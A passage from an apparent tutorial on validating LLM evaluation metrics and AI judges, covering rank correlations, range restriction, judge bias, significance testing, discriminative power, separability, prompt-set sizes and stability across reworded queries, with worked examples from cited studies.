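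Some judges give marks instead of choosing between answers, and their developers often report a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of marks follow a straight line. A judge that marks every answer 0.3 too low can still have a perfect correlation with people. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 AI judges on 1,994 answers to questions with known reference answers. Three people had marked each answer 0, 0.5 or 1. Thirty-six judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human mark, but only 27 of those also passed a second test based on kappa.

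The second test matters to a developer who plans to release any model that scores above 0.8, because the scores themselves need to be right. It matters less to a developer who only wants a ranking, because scoring every model too low by the same amount doesn't change their order.

The second test also sorts judges by their kappa with people. Han and colleagues call a judge "human-like" if this kappa is within one standard deviation of people's kappa with each other, and "super-consistent" if it is above that range. They suggest that the four super-consistent judges may be either more reliable or too simple. The standard deviation comes from only three pairs of annotators, so the boundary is rough. A high kappa alone is no reason for suspicion, because a judge that predicts the majority well should also agree with people more often than they agree with each other, as the noise ceiling showed.

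### Agreement on the order of models

Spearman's rho compares each model's place in the two rankings. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then without ties

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)).

Because rho squares the differences, one model far out of place costs more than several models slightly out of place. Kendall's tau counts pairs of models instead. If the two rankings order C pairs alike and D pairs differently, then

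τ = (C − D) / √[(C + D + T₁)(C + D + T₂)],

where T₁ is the number of pairs tied only in the metric's ranking and T₂ the number tied only in the human one. Without ties, the denominator is just the number of pairs, and (1 + τ)/2 is the share of pairs that the metric gets right. A tau of 0.80 therefore means 90% of pairs.

Rho and tau can give different values for the same two rankings. If a metric puts the best of ten models last and leaves the others in order, rho is 0.45 and tau is 0.60. When the errors are small and scattered, rho is usually higher. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared a ranking by GPT-4o with Arena's and got a rho of 0.94 and a tau of 0.80. A rho of 0.94 in one paper and a tau of 0.80 in another may therefore reflect the same level of agreement.

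Both coefficients count a mistake at the bottom of the ranking as heavily as one at the top, but people who read leaderboards mostly want to know which models are best. Balog and colleagues cite a critique by Clarke and Dietz, who found that AI judges of search results failed to reliably identify the best systems, even though studies had reported strong agreement on the overall ranking.

Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson proposed a top-weighted tau for search evaluation in 2008. Start at second place in the metric's ranking and go down. At each place i, take the i − 1 models above it and work out the share that people also rank above it. Then

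τ_AP = 2 × (average of these shares) − 1.

Suppose a metric ranks five models correctly except that it swaps two neighbors. If it swaps the last two, the top-weighted tau is 0.875. If it swaps the first two, the top-weighted tau is 0.50, because only one model is ranked above second place and that model should be below it. Kendall's tau is 0.80 in both cases. The extra weight on the top is a drawback when the human votes can't separate the best models, because errors then lower the coefficient most where the human order is least certain.

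None of these rank correlations uses the size of the gaps between models. A metric that gives two models almost the same score gets full credit for the pair if it puts them in the right order, even when people prefer one of them three to one.

### How weak models inflate a correlation

If a metric ranks ten strong models of similar quality at random, its tau is zero on average. Suppose we add ten weak models, which the metric correctly places below all the strong ones but also ranks at random among themselves. Of the 190 pairs, the metric now gets right all 100 that match a strong model with a weak one, plus about half of the other 90. Tau rises to 0.53 and rho to 0.75, although the metric is no better at choosing among the strong models.

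In the reverse case, called range restriction, a correlation found across a wide range shrinks when the range narrows. The data behind AlignEval show how large the effect is in practice.

AlignEval ranks models by how well they judge other models' answers. Using this ranking to estimate human preference depends on two assumptions, that good judges also write answers a strong AI judge prefers and that this judge's preferences are close to people's. The correlation of 0.97 reported earlier supports only the first assumption, because it involved no human votes.

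Liu and colleagues ranked 23 models with AlignEval and several rival metrics and compared the results with Arena's style-controlled ranks from 18 April 2025. They built two versions of AlignEval, one with labels from GPT-4o and one with labels from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both used only pairs of responses on which GPT-4o gave the same verdict whichever response came first. Each model's score was its agreement with the labels, measured by kappa. The rank correlation (rho) with the human ranks was 0.856 for the GPT-4o version and 0.885 for the Claude version. Each version also seemed to favour models from the same family as its labeller. The GPT-4o version ranked an earlier GPT-4o second and the Claude version ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first, while Arena voters placed them third and fourth among the 23.

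The 23 models ranged from 10th place on Arena (Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash) to 119th (Tulu 2, an older open model), and they form 253 pairs. IFEval, which tests models on instructions that a program can check, orders 218 of these pairs as the voters did and 33 the other way, with two tied, for a tau of 0.73. Among the ten models that voters ranked highest, it gets 29 pairs right and 14 wrong, and tau drops to 0.34. The version of AlpacaEval that corrects for answer length gets 193 pairs right and 58 wrong across all the models, but only 25 right and 19 wrong among the top ten. Results for two other metrics are similar.

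| Metric | Tau, all 23 models | Tau, ten highest-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| IFEval | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| AlignEval, Claude labels | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.54 | 0.13 |

Most of the high values in the middle column come from easy pairs. Of the 130 pairs that match a top-ten model with a lower-ranked one, IFEval gets 124 right.

The values in the right-hand column are too noisy to show which metric is best. If a metric ordered ten models at random, tau would have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so even AlignEval's 0.43 is less than two standard deviations from zero. Some of the drop also comes from the human ranks, because four of the ten models ranked 37, 37, 38 and 41, close enough that a modest number of new votes could change their order. Even so, the 0.7s in the middle column are little help in choosing among the better models.

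The top-weighted tau shows a similar problem without discarding any models. Across all 23, it is about 0.56 for IFEval and 0.33 for length-controlled AlpacaEval, well below their ordinary taus. AlpacaEval's tau of 0.54 and rho of 0.746 are almost exactly what the coin-tossing metric would get, so we can't tell from those two numbers whether AlpacaEval behaves like that metric.

A wide spread in system quality also inflates answer-level agreement. In Hwang and colleagues' study of research reports, the benchmark agreed with the experts on 83.7% of pairs when the reports came from the best and worst of the six systems, but on only 43.4% when they came from the best two. The experts' agreement with each other fell much less, from 73.1% to 55.3%. The benchmark therefore agreed with the experts more often than they agreed with each other on the easy comparison, but less often on the hard one.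 Reporting only one of these results would have misled readers.

### What a free test already achieves

IFEval costs nothing to mark, and its instructions about things like format leave out most of what people care about in an answer. Yet Liu and colleagues found a rho of 0.919 between its ranking and Arena's, using its looser marking rule. Arena-Hard, which needs a paid judge, reached 0.905, and GPT-4o as a judge on the same prompts reached 0.911. Length-controlled AlpacaEval reached only 0.746. (The IFEval scores printed in the paper give a rho of 0.90, between the results for its strict and loose rules, so the taus above may differ slightly from those under the loose rule.)

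This is probably because more capable models do better at almost everything. When models differ greatly in ability, any decent test of ability will agree with the votes, even if it doesn't measure what voters like. So a new metric with a rho of 0.90 across a wide range of models matches a free format test, and its developers still have to show what it adds.

Averaging each model's rank on the new metric, AlignEval, with its rank on the free one, IFEval, raised rho from 0.919 to 0.946 with either set of labels. This gain is small for 23 models, since moving one model seven places in a perfect ranking of that length would lower rho by about as much. Adding IFEval to GPT-4o's judgments gave the highest value, 0.958.

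The comparison also depends on which human ranking the tester uses. Against Arena's ranks without style control, Arena-Hard had a rho of 0.936 and IFEval 0.893, so the order of the two metrics reversed. A claim that a new metric beats the old ones is therefore weak if it holds for only one version of the human ranking.

A tester also cannot rely on the correlations published for older metrics. Gao and colleagues describe AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard as having correlations of around 0.95 with Arena, but they measured 0.91 in their own experiment, which used AlpacaEval's prompts, GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and 18 models from mid-2024. Less than a year later, Liu and colleagues measured 0.746 for length-controlled AlpacaEval. They report that every benchmark they tested fell below the correlation reported at its release, and that AlpacaEval and MixEval fell furthest. They suspect the reason is that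 the newer, stronger models are harder to tell apart.

That is plausible, but other things also changed between those measurements, including the set of models and the human ranks. Style control alone accounts for part of the gap, since AlpacaEval's correlation with the uncontrolled ranks was 0.815. To compare a new metric fairly with an old one, a tester has to run both on the same models and check them against the same votes. It also makes sense to include even cruder baselines, such as the length of a model's answers or its release date. If newer models usually win, a list sorted by date may match human rankings well.

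### Counting only the close pairs

Cutting a list down to its top ten is a crude way to focus on hard comparisons, because the first and tenth models may still be far apart. Gao and colleagues instead chose the pairs directly. Their restricted tau uses only pairs that meet two conditions: the models' Arena ratings differ by no more than some threshold u, and their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. The formula is otherwise the same:

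τ_u = (C_u − D_u) / √[(C_u + D_u + T₁,u)(C_u + D_u + T₂,u)],

with every count taken over the chosen pairs. The second condition leaves out models that the votes can't separate.

They tried this with 18 models that ranked highly on Arena in July 2024 and 12 AI judges, using the prompts of both AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. As the threshold shrank, agreement fell sharply for almost every combination. With AlpacaEval's prompts and GPT-4o as the judge, it fell by 25 points for pairs whose ratings differed by about 40 points. When this judge compared answers directly, its tau over all pairs was about 0.75. A drop of 25 points would leave it near 0.50, which means ordering three out of four pairs correctly.

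A gap of 40 rating points means the better model wins about 56% of votes. Many of the comparisons people care about involve smaller gaps, since the top ten models in the public Arena example were all within 63 points of each other.

Individual tau values at the smallest thresholds are not very reliable because they are based on so few pairs. Eighteen models form 153 pairs, and the strictest setting used 5% of them, or about eight, so a single reversal changes tau by 0.25. The general decline is still convincing because it appeared across so many judges and both sets of prompts. A tester who wants a firm estimate for close pairs needs more models of similar quality and enough votes to rank them.

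The restricted tau is more useful than the ordinary one for most practical decisions, because developers often compare versions of the same model, which are usually close in quality. Balog and colleagues describe the same problem in search, where evaluations often include dozens of very different systems but practitioners need to compare a few good ones or small variations of one system. They warn that adding more varied systems can raise the correlation even if the judge can't tell the best systems apart.

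### Why the most accurate judge may not rank models best

An AI judge's accuracy on single answers can be a poor guide to how well it ranks models. Gao and colleagues ranked AI judges by their accuracy on single answers, using several sets of human votes, and again by how well each judge's ranking of models matched the human one. The two lists of judges often differed, and they differed substantially even on AlpacaFarm, where both lists came from the same prompts, models and votes. The lists based on model rankings were similar across datasets.

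As with human assessors, a judge's errors cancel out only if they don't consistently favour one model. Suppose people prefer model A to model B on 55 of every 100 prompts. Judge X agrees with people 70% of the time, and its errors are random. It picks A on 70% of the 55 prompts that A won and on 30% of the 45 that B won, or 52 in all, so A still comes out ahead. Judge Y agrees with people 80% of the time, but all its errors favour B, perhaps because B writes longer answers. It picks A on only 35 prompts, so it ranks B well ahead even though it agrees with people more often than Judge X does. Using more prompts won't correct this.

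Judge X's random errors are a drawback too, because they shrink A's lead from 55–45 to 52–48. By the earlier vote counts, detecting the smaller lead takes about 4,900 comparisons instead of 780. AI comparisons are cheap, so this is often affordable. A judge that makes more mistakes can therefore be worth using to rank models if its mistakes are spread evenly.

A tester can look for the harmful kind of error by counting how often each model gains when the judge and people disagree about a pair of answers. On the 20% of pairs where judge Y and people disagree, B gains every time, which Y's overall accuracy of 80% does not show.

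How a developer uses a judge can matter as much as which judge it is. Gao and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, mark answers to AlpacaEval's prompts one at a time. Ranking models by their median mark gave a rho of 0.18 with Arena's ranking, and ranking them by their mean mark gave 0.56. When they turned the same marks into wins and losses on each prompt and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, rho rose to 0.88. The judge had given most answers very similar marks, and the median and mean hid small differences between two answers to the same prompt. Asking the judge to pick the better of two answers instead gave 0.90.

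Arena-Hard asks its judge to choose among five verdicts, from much worse to much better. This usually matched the human ranking less closely than having the judge simply pick a winner. For Llama on AlpacaEval's prompts, the five-way choice cut rho from 0.90 to 0.50. Gao and colleagues suggest that weaker judges have trouble following the more complex instructions.

The prompts also mattered. As a judge, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B had a rho of 0.49 on AlpacaEval's prompts and 0.84 on Arena-Hard's. A claim such as "GPT-4o is a valid judge" is therefore incomplete. A tester validates a particular combination of judge, prompts, question and method of adding up the results, and changing any of these means checking again.

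### Whether a judge can replace an annotator

When people disagree a lot, a tester may want to know whether the AI judge is at least as good as another human volunteer. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) designed the alternative annotator test for this purpose. It removes one person from the group and compares how well that person and the judge agree with everyone else. For each item, both get a score equal to the share of the remaining people who gave the same answer. The test then puts the person back and repeats the process for each of the others.

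The test's main result is the winning rate, which is based on a separate significance test against each person, with a correction for running many tests. It also gives a simpler result, the advantage probability, which is the share of all comparisons in which the judge's score is at least as high as the removed person's.

In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) used the test to check an AI judge of persuasive writing. They had developed a method for generating arguments and needed a cheap way to rate thousands of them, so they compared OpenAI's GPT-5-mini with 288 online participants. Each participant read ten pairs of arguments for banning single-use plastics, drawn from a pool of 50, and chose the more persuasive argument in each pair. The task was very subjective. Two participants agreed on only 56.0% of pairs, and Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance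 agreement like kappa, was 0.118. GPT-5-mini matched the majority on 72.0% of pairs and had an advantage probability of 0.841.

GPT-5-mini's score of 0.841 is less impressive than it sounds, because draws count in the judge's favour. With two options, the judge loses only if it picks the less popular answer and the removed person picks the more popular one. People sided with the majority 65% of the time, so a judge that chose at random would lose about 33% of comparisons and score 0.67. Another randomly chosen participant would score about 0.78, since two participants disagreed 44% of the time and each would lose half of those cases. A judge that always matched the majority would score close to 1. GPT-5-mini therefore predicted the group modestly better than a typical participant would.

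The small number of pairs also limits the result. About 58 people voted on each pair, which makes the majority fairly reliable, but the judge gave verdicts on only 50 pairs. It matched the majority on 36 of them, or 72%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60% to 84%. Recruiting more participants for the same pairs would hardly narrow that interval.

The advantage probability can also move in the opposite direction from accuracy. It was higher on pairs the judge had previously rated as close (0.860) than on pairs with a large gap (0.823), but the judge matched the majority slightly less often on the close pairs (70.6% against 75.0%). Each group had only 16 or 17 pairs, so neither difference means much, but a tester should report both the advantage probability and the accuracy.

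Bamberger and colleagues set the winning rate aside because ten pairs per person were too few for the individual tests. By a rough calculation, the judge and a given participant would choose differently on only about four of the ten pairs. Even if the judge agreed with the group on all four, the chance of that result under a simple sign test would be 1 in 16 for two equally good raters, which misses the usual 5% standard even before any correction for multiple tests. A study that uses this test would do better with fewer people who each judge many more pairs.

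## Testing whether the metric can tell two models apart

A rank correlation treats a metric's ranking as exact, but the scores behind it depend on which prompts the tester used. If model A averages 7.0 and model B averages 6.9, another prompt set might well reverse them. Discriminative power is the share of pairs of candidate models whose difference on the metric is statistically significant, meaning larger than chance variation in the prompts would easily explain.

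The retrieval researcher Tetsuya Sakai introduced this measure in 2006. In *Metrics, Statistics, Tests* (2013), he argues that metrics with low discriminative power aren't useful because they can't give conclusive results. A developer who gets "no significant difference" every time they compare two versions of a model learns very little, even if the metric would agree with people given unlimited prompts.

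### Sakai's bootstrap method

Suppose a reward model marks the answers of two models to six prompts.

| Prompt | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | +2 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | +1 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | −1 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | +4 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| 6 | 7 | 5 | +2 |

A averages 7.0 and B averages 5.5. The test uses the difference on each prompt because some prompts are hard for every model, and subtracting one mark from the other removes that shared difficulty. Here the mean difference is 1.5 and the standard deviation s of the differences is 1.64. For n prompts, the test statistic is

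t = mean difference / (s / √n) = 1.5 / (1.64 / √6) = 2.24.

The tester then works out how large t could get by luck if the two models were equally good. Subtracting 1.5 from every difference leaves 0.5, −0.5, −2.5, 2.5, −0.5 and 0.5, which have the same spread as before but a mean of zero. The tester draws a sample of six from these numbers at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, and computes t again. One sample might be 0.5, 2.5, −0.5, 2.5, 0.5 and 0.5, which gives a t of 2.0. The tester repeats this for 1,000 samples, and the p-value is the share of them in which t is at least as far from zero as the original 2.24.

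The tester repeats this for every pair of models. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so each metric gets 190 p-values. If 95 of them are below 0.05, the metric's discriminative power at the 5% level is 50%. The tester then sorts each metric's p-values and plots them as a curve. The metric whose curve stays near zero for the most pairs has the highest discriminative power. The curves also show whether one metric beats another only at the 5% level.

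The same draws can also be used to estimate how big a difference must be to be significant, as Sakai (2007) explains in *Evaluating Information Retrieval Metrics Based on Bootstrap Hypothesis Tests*. For each pair of models, the tester finds the draw whose t falls just inside the most extreme 5% and notes its mean difference. The largest of these differences across all pairs is a cautious rule of thumb for that metric and number of prompts. The older swap method estimates something similar by splitting the prompts in half and counting how often the two halves give different winners. Sakai found that the two methods give generally consistent results.

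### Which test to use

A randomization test, also called a permutation test, is another way to get the p-values besides the bootstrap, and it is simple enough to do by hand on the same six prompts. If the two models are equally good, either could have received either mark on each prompt, so each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative. Six prompts allow 2⁶ = 64 equally likely patterns of signs. The actual differences add up to 9, and the highest possible total is 11. The total reaches 9 or more only if all six differences are positive or if exactly one of the three differences of size 1 is negative, which makes four patterns. Another four patterns give −9 or less. The p-value is therefore 8/64, or 0.125, so A's lead isn't significant even though A won five of the six prompts.

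If one model wins on all six prompts, the p-value is 2/64, or 0.031. Winning on five out of five gives 0.063, so this test cannot reach the 5% level with fewer than six prompts. With hundreds of prompts, there are too many patterns to list, so software uses a random sample of them.

Most retrieval researchers use the paired t-test, which compares t with a standard table instead of using simulation. It gives a p-value of 0.076 for the six prompts. They argued for decades about whether to trust the test, because retrieval scores rarely follow the bell curve it assumes. Urbano, Lima and Hanjalic (2019), in *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval*, settled much of the argument by simulation. They fitted statistical models to real TREC runs, generated scores on new topics for pairs of systems whose true difference they had set, and computed more than 500 million p-values.

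When the two systems were equal, a test at the 5% level should have found a significant difference 5% of the time. With 50 topics, the t-test and the randomization test both did so, while the bootstrap found one 5.9% of the time. That figure may not apply exactly to Sakai's bootstrap, which divides by the standard error, because Urbano and colleagues resampled plain means. The Wilcoxon and sign tests, which don't use the exact sizes of the differences, made more errors as the number of topics grew. Urbano and colleagues recommend the t-test for comparing averages and the randomization test for other statistics, though the choice between these two tests makes little difference for a prompt set of ordinary size.

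In the simulation, with 50 topics and a true difference of 0.01 in average precision, the t-test gave a significant result in 9.5% of comparisons, and about 7% of those significant results favoured the worse system. A tester comparing two close models on few prompts will usually find no significant difference, and will occasionally conclude that the worse model is better.

### Correcting for many pairs

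Ten candidate models make 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, separate tests at the 5% level would still produce about two significant differences on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁵, or 90%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Each pair would then need a p-value below 0.0011.

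Tukey's honestly significant difference test compares all the pairs of models together. In its randomized version, the tester shuffles each prompt's scores among all the models, computes every model's average, and records the gap between the highest and lowest averages. After many shuffles, a pair's p-value is the share of shuffles in which that gap was at least as large as the actual gap between the pair's averages. The test is strict because the luckiest and unluckiest of ten equal models will be further apart than two models chosen in advance. NTCIR (2016), a Japanese counterpart of TREC, distributes Sakai's software for both approaches and calls the Tukey version more appropriate than separate bootstrap tests.

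Correcting for multiple comparisons can change what a leaderboard seems to show. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed a public comparison of nine language models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. After correction for all 36 pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant.

Correcting for multiple comparisons lowers discriminative power, so a figure from uncorrected tests isn't comparable with one from Tukey's test. To be compared fairly, two metrics must be run on the same answers, as with correlations, and also evaluated with the same significance test.

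### Separability

Developers of language-model benchmarks usually report a related number called separability. They resample the prompts many times to get a 95% confidence interval for each model's score, then calculate the share of model pairs whose intervals don't overlap. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which introduced Arena-Hard, reports that the benchmark has a separability of 87.4%, higher than that of the Chatbot Arena ranking, which was built on over a million votes.

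Requiring two intervals not to overlap is stricter than testing the difference. If both scores have the same standard error and are independent, the intervals separate only when the gap between the scores exceeds 3.9 standard errors, while an ordinary test at the 5% level needs a gap of 2.8. The stricter rule corresponds to a p-value of about 0.006. It also doesn't account for both models having answered the same prompts, which would help a paired test detect smaller differences. A benchmark with a separability of 80% would therefore probably have a discriminative power above 80% by Sakai's uncorrected method.

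Separability also depends on which models are compared. *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (2024) reports separability of 84.4% for its own benchmark, 80% for Arena-Hard and 73.3% for length-controlled AlpacaEval. Arena-Hard's own developers had measured 87.4% for Arena-Hard. The 2024 paper ranks ten models, which form 45 pairs, so the three benchmarks separated 38, 36 and 33 pairs. A two-pair lead is weak evidence that the new benchmark is more sensitive than Arena-Hard.

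The Arena-Hard paper also combines separability with agreement. For each pair of models, a benchmark gets 1 if it and Arena both separate the pair in the same order, −1 if they separate it in opposite orders, and 0 if either fails to separate it. The average over all pairs was 90.8% for Arena-Hard and 22.6% for MT-bench, although MT-bench's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with Arena's. MT-bench has only 80 questions, so it probably put most models in roughly the right place without being able to show that any two models next to each other in the ranking differed.

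### How many prompts a comparison needs

A tester can estimate the required number of prompts from the size of the difference relative to its spread. If d is the mean difference between two models divided by the standard deviation of the per-prompt differences, then a two-sided 5% test has an 80% chance of detecting it with about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 7.84 / d² prompts.

Suppose an AI judge compares two candidates with the same baseline, their true win rates are 52% and 50%, and the judge gives both the same result on three quarters of the prompts. The per-prompt difference is then +1, 0 or −1, with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so d is about 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 and the tester needs about 4,900 prompts. Arena-Hard's 500 prompts would be enough to detect a gap of about six points, and AlpacaEval's 805 would be enough for about five.

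A tester who already has a large prompt set can directly measure how many prompts are needed to tell two models apart. Zhou, Moschitti and Class (2026) did this in *Rank-Deviation Quality*, which proposes a metric for search results that compares a ranked list with an ordered list of good answers. They used 5,000 queries about places such as restaurants and hotels, 12 systems and 13 versions of various metrics. For each pair of systems and each sample size, they drew 300 random subsets of the queries, ran a randomization test on each, and recorded how often the result was significant. The number of queries a pair needs is the sample size at which 80% of the tests are significant.

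| Metric | Median power with 100 queries | Median queries for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-Deviation Quality, best version | 0.35 | 350 |
| Rank-biased precision, best version | 0.29 | 450 |
| Mean average precision | 0.18 | 1,000 |

The choice of metric can thus nearly triple the number of queries required. But the medians don't reflect the hardest comparisons. For the most difficult tenth of pairs, even the best metric had a power of 0.06 or less with 100 queries, barely more than the 5% false-alarm rate.

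The new metric's advantage is less certain than it appears in the table. The best version was one of 25 settings that Zhou and colleagues tried, and nine of the 25 did no better than rank-biased precision. On public TREC data with four systems and 100 queries, an established metric had more power than the new one (0.44 against 0.37). Zhou and colleagues also suggest that some of the gain may come from their metric producing fewer tied scores, which makes small differences easier to detect. An AI judge that scores answers from 1 to 100 could gain power over one that scores from 1 to 5 in the same way, even if the extra steps don't match differences people notice.

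Detecting changes in rare events requires especially large prompt sets. If one model gives an unsafe answer to 1% of prompts and its successor to 0.5%, detecting the improvement takes about 4,670 prompts per model, according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026). HarmBench, a widely cited safety test with 400 prompts, would detect it 19% of the time. None of the eight test suites in that analysis had an 80% chance of detecting it.

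Language models can also answer the same prompt differently each time, which adds noise that search engines mostly lack. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that a tester needs nine complete runs per agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks) to detect a two-point improvement with 80% power, and 15 runs for 95% power. Repeating runs averages out the variation in the answers, but it doesn't show whether the result would hold on other prompts.

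### Why power is not validity

A metric that scored Microsoft's search engine, Bing, above Google on every query, whatever the results, would separate the two perfectly and be useless. Sanderson raised this objection, and Sakai replied that such a metric is cheating. A real metric computes its score from the system's output and the human judgments, with no information about which output came from Google.

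This reply works less well for language models, because the output can reveal which model wrote it. A metric that counts words follows Sakai's rule because it uses only the answer. It would separate a wordy model from a terse one with very few prompts, but it wouldn't measure which answers were better. An AI judge that favours long answers, or answers in its own style, has a milder form of the same problem.

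In one retrieval study, power rose for reasons unrelated to users. In *New Metrics to Encourage Innovation and Diversity in Information Retrieval Approaches*, Türkmen, Lease and Kutlu (2023) changed two standard metrics to reward research groups for trying unusual methods. A relevant document counted for more if other systems had missed it. At the strongest setting, it counted as 1 if every system found it and 1.9 if nine out of ten missed it. They then counted the pairs of systems that differed significantly under Tukey's test at the 5% level.

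| Collection | All pairs | Precision at 100, standard | Precision at 100, rare documents rewarded | Average precision, standard | Average precision, rare documents rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-5 | 1,830 | 598 | 728 | 541 | 701 |
| TREC-8 | 8,256 | 3,666 | 3,825 | 3,731 | 4,048 |
| Web Track 2014 | 406 | 218 | 213 | 211 | 214 |
| Deep Learning Track 2020 | 2,016 | 61 | 237 | 320 | 376 |

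Discriminative power rose in seven of the eight comparisons and nearly quadrupled in one. Türkmen and colleagues acknowledge that users have no obvious reason to prefer rare documents, which may even be less relevant on average. For a topic about the latest developments in robotics, the rarest relevant document they examined was an article about nuclear terrorism that mentioned a diving robot. Someone who chose between the old and new metrics by discriminative power alone would usually choose the new one, which gives more credit for finding this article.

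### The RECOM study

In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) measured both properties using five open language models of similar size. They gave the models 11,528 questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit and scored each answer by its similarity to the replies people had posted. For validity, they compared these scores with the scores of answers paired at random with the wrong question. For discrimination, they took the largest difference between any two models. They expressed both as Cohen's d, a difference divided by its standard deviation.

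Cosine similarity converts two texts into lists of numbers and measures how closely the lists point in the same direction. Its validity, measured as the d between real and mismatched answers, was high at about 2, but its d between models was always below 0.1. BERTScore precision, which measures how well each word of an answer matches some word in a reply, had a lower validity of about 0.8 but a d between models of up to 0.63. Krishnappa and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between validity and discrimination.

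Most of BERTScore's ability to tell the models apart came from answer length. It ranked the five models in order from the shortest average answer (12 words) to the longest (33 words), with the bottom two almost tied. The Reddit replies were short too, so a short answer was more likely to match one of them word for word. Krishnappa and colleagues fitted one line relating score to word count across all the models' answers, subtracted its predictions from the scores, and compared the models again. The largest d fell from 0.63 to 0.09, which by the formula above raises the number of prompts needed from about 20 to about 970.

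The evidence for a general trade-off is weaker. Nobody had established which of the five models gave better answers, and if they were equally good, almost identical scores would be correct. Three AI judges also found little difference in how well the models reflected the Reddit replies. The judges did separate the models on relevance, but their ranking again followed length. One metric, MoverScore, kept nearly all of its modest ability to separate the models after the length correction. "Validity" in this study also means only that a metric can identify an answer to the right question, which is much easier than identifying a good answer. The length result is more useful to a tester, because anyone can apply the same correction to a new metric. If the correction removes most of the metric's ability to separate models, the tester should find out whether people prefer the shorter or longer answers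 before trusting it.

The study also shows a limit of counting significant pairs. With 11,528 questions, any d above about 0.02 is significant, so even cosine similarity could separate many pairs by Sakai's method. Krishnappa and colleagues reported effect sizes for this reason. On very large prompt sets, where nearly every difference becomes significant, d is the better measure of a metric's sensitivity.

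### Gaining power by comparing directly

Some gains in power come from using the available information better. In *Offline Retrieval Evaluation Without Evaluation Metrics*, Diaz and Ferraro (2022) compared ranked lists directly instead of scoring each one. In their method, recall-paired preference, one hypothetical user wants a single relevant document, another wants two, and so on. Each user prefers the list that supplies enough relevant documents sooner, and the method averages these preferences.

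Suppose list X has relevant documents in places 1, 8 and 9, and list Y has them in places 2, 3 and 4. The user who wants one relevant document prefers X, and the users who want two or three prefer Y, so Y wins two to one. Reciprocal rank, a metric that uses only the first relevant document, scores X higher. Most standard metrics give little weight to documents far down the list, so many of the assessors' labels have little effect on the score.

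On a TREC collection with 249 queries, the new method separated 63% of pairs of systems under Tukey's test, compared with 55% for the standard metric nDCG and 23% for reciprocal rank. On a 2020 collection it separated 46%, compared with 21% for nDCG, but on a 2014 collection it did slightly worse than nDCG (49% against 50%). Its rankings of systems had an average rank correlation (tau) of 0.86 to 0.87 with those of two standard metrics, which had a tau of 0.89 with each other.

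Diaz and Ferraro caution that this power is "not alone sufficient to demonstrate effectiveness", and suggest that their method may measure the same thing as the older metrics, but more sensitively. The correlations support that, but they compare the method with other metrics, not with people's preferences. The method also gives as much weight to a user who wants fifty documents as to one who wants a single answer, which is probably wrong for most web searches.

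A test that uses an AI judge can similarly gain statistical power by having the judge compare two answers instead of scoring each one separately. This may also make the judge more sensitive to small differences in length or style, so the tester should repeat the length check on the comparisons.

### Reading power and agreement together

In *A Meta-Evaluation of C/W/L/A Metrics*, Chen and Sakai (2023) describe statistical stability and user satisfaction as separate dimensions. A metric can therefore be strong on one and weak on the other.

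A metric with high power and high agreement with people is a good candidate, unless both results came from comparing very unequal models. To check, the tester can take only the pairs of similar models whose scores on the metric differ significantly and count how many of those pairs people rank in the same order.

When agreement is high and power is low, the metric ranks models in the right order, but the tester needs more prompts to tell them apart reliably. The formula for n gives a rough estimate of how many. Running that many prompts is often affordable with a reward model but sometimes too expensive with an AI judge. Until the tester has run them, they should report close models as tied.

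When a metric has low power and also agrees poorly with people, the poor agreement is hard to interpret, because random noise in the metric's scores lowers both. The tester should add prompts and measure agreement again. If agreement rises, noise was at least part of the problem, and if it stays low, the metric is probably measuring something other than what people prefer.

A metric with high power and low agreement is the most dangerous kind, because its results look conclusive. It consistently measures something people don't care about, such as length, or rewards something they dislike. Adding prompts only shrinks the p-values, so a developer who relies on the metric will become more confident in the wrong model.

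## Testing whether the result survives new prompts or a new judge

A metric is stable to the extent that its conclusions stay the same when the prompts or the judge change. A significance test uses one prompt set to predict whether another would give the same winner. A tester can also check this directly by repeating the comparison on other prompts and counting how often the winner changes. The tester should also repeat the comparison with other judges, because a p-value computed from one judge's verdicts doesn't measure whether another judge would pick the same winner.

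### Rewording the same requests

For their stability experiment in 2000, Buckley and Voorhees used a TREC collection in which people had written 21 versions of the same 50 queries. Nine retrieval methods had been run on every version. For each version, Buckley and Voorhees averaged each method's scores and noted which method in each pair scored higher. They counted a pair as tied if the difference fell below a threshold they called the fuzziness value.

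If method A usually beats method B, every version on which B wins counts as an error. Buckley and Voorhees added these up over all pairs of methods:

error rate = sum of the smaller of (A ahead, B ahead) / sum of (A ahead + B ahead + ties).

Suppose A is ahead on 14 versions, B on four, and they tie on three. Because A leads overall, B's four wins count as errors, so the pair contributes four errors in 21 comparisons, or 19%. Coin tosses without ties would give about 41% rather than 50%, because whichever method wins more tosses counts as the right answer.

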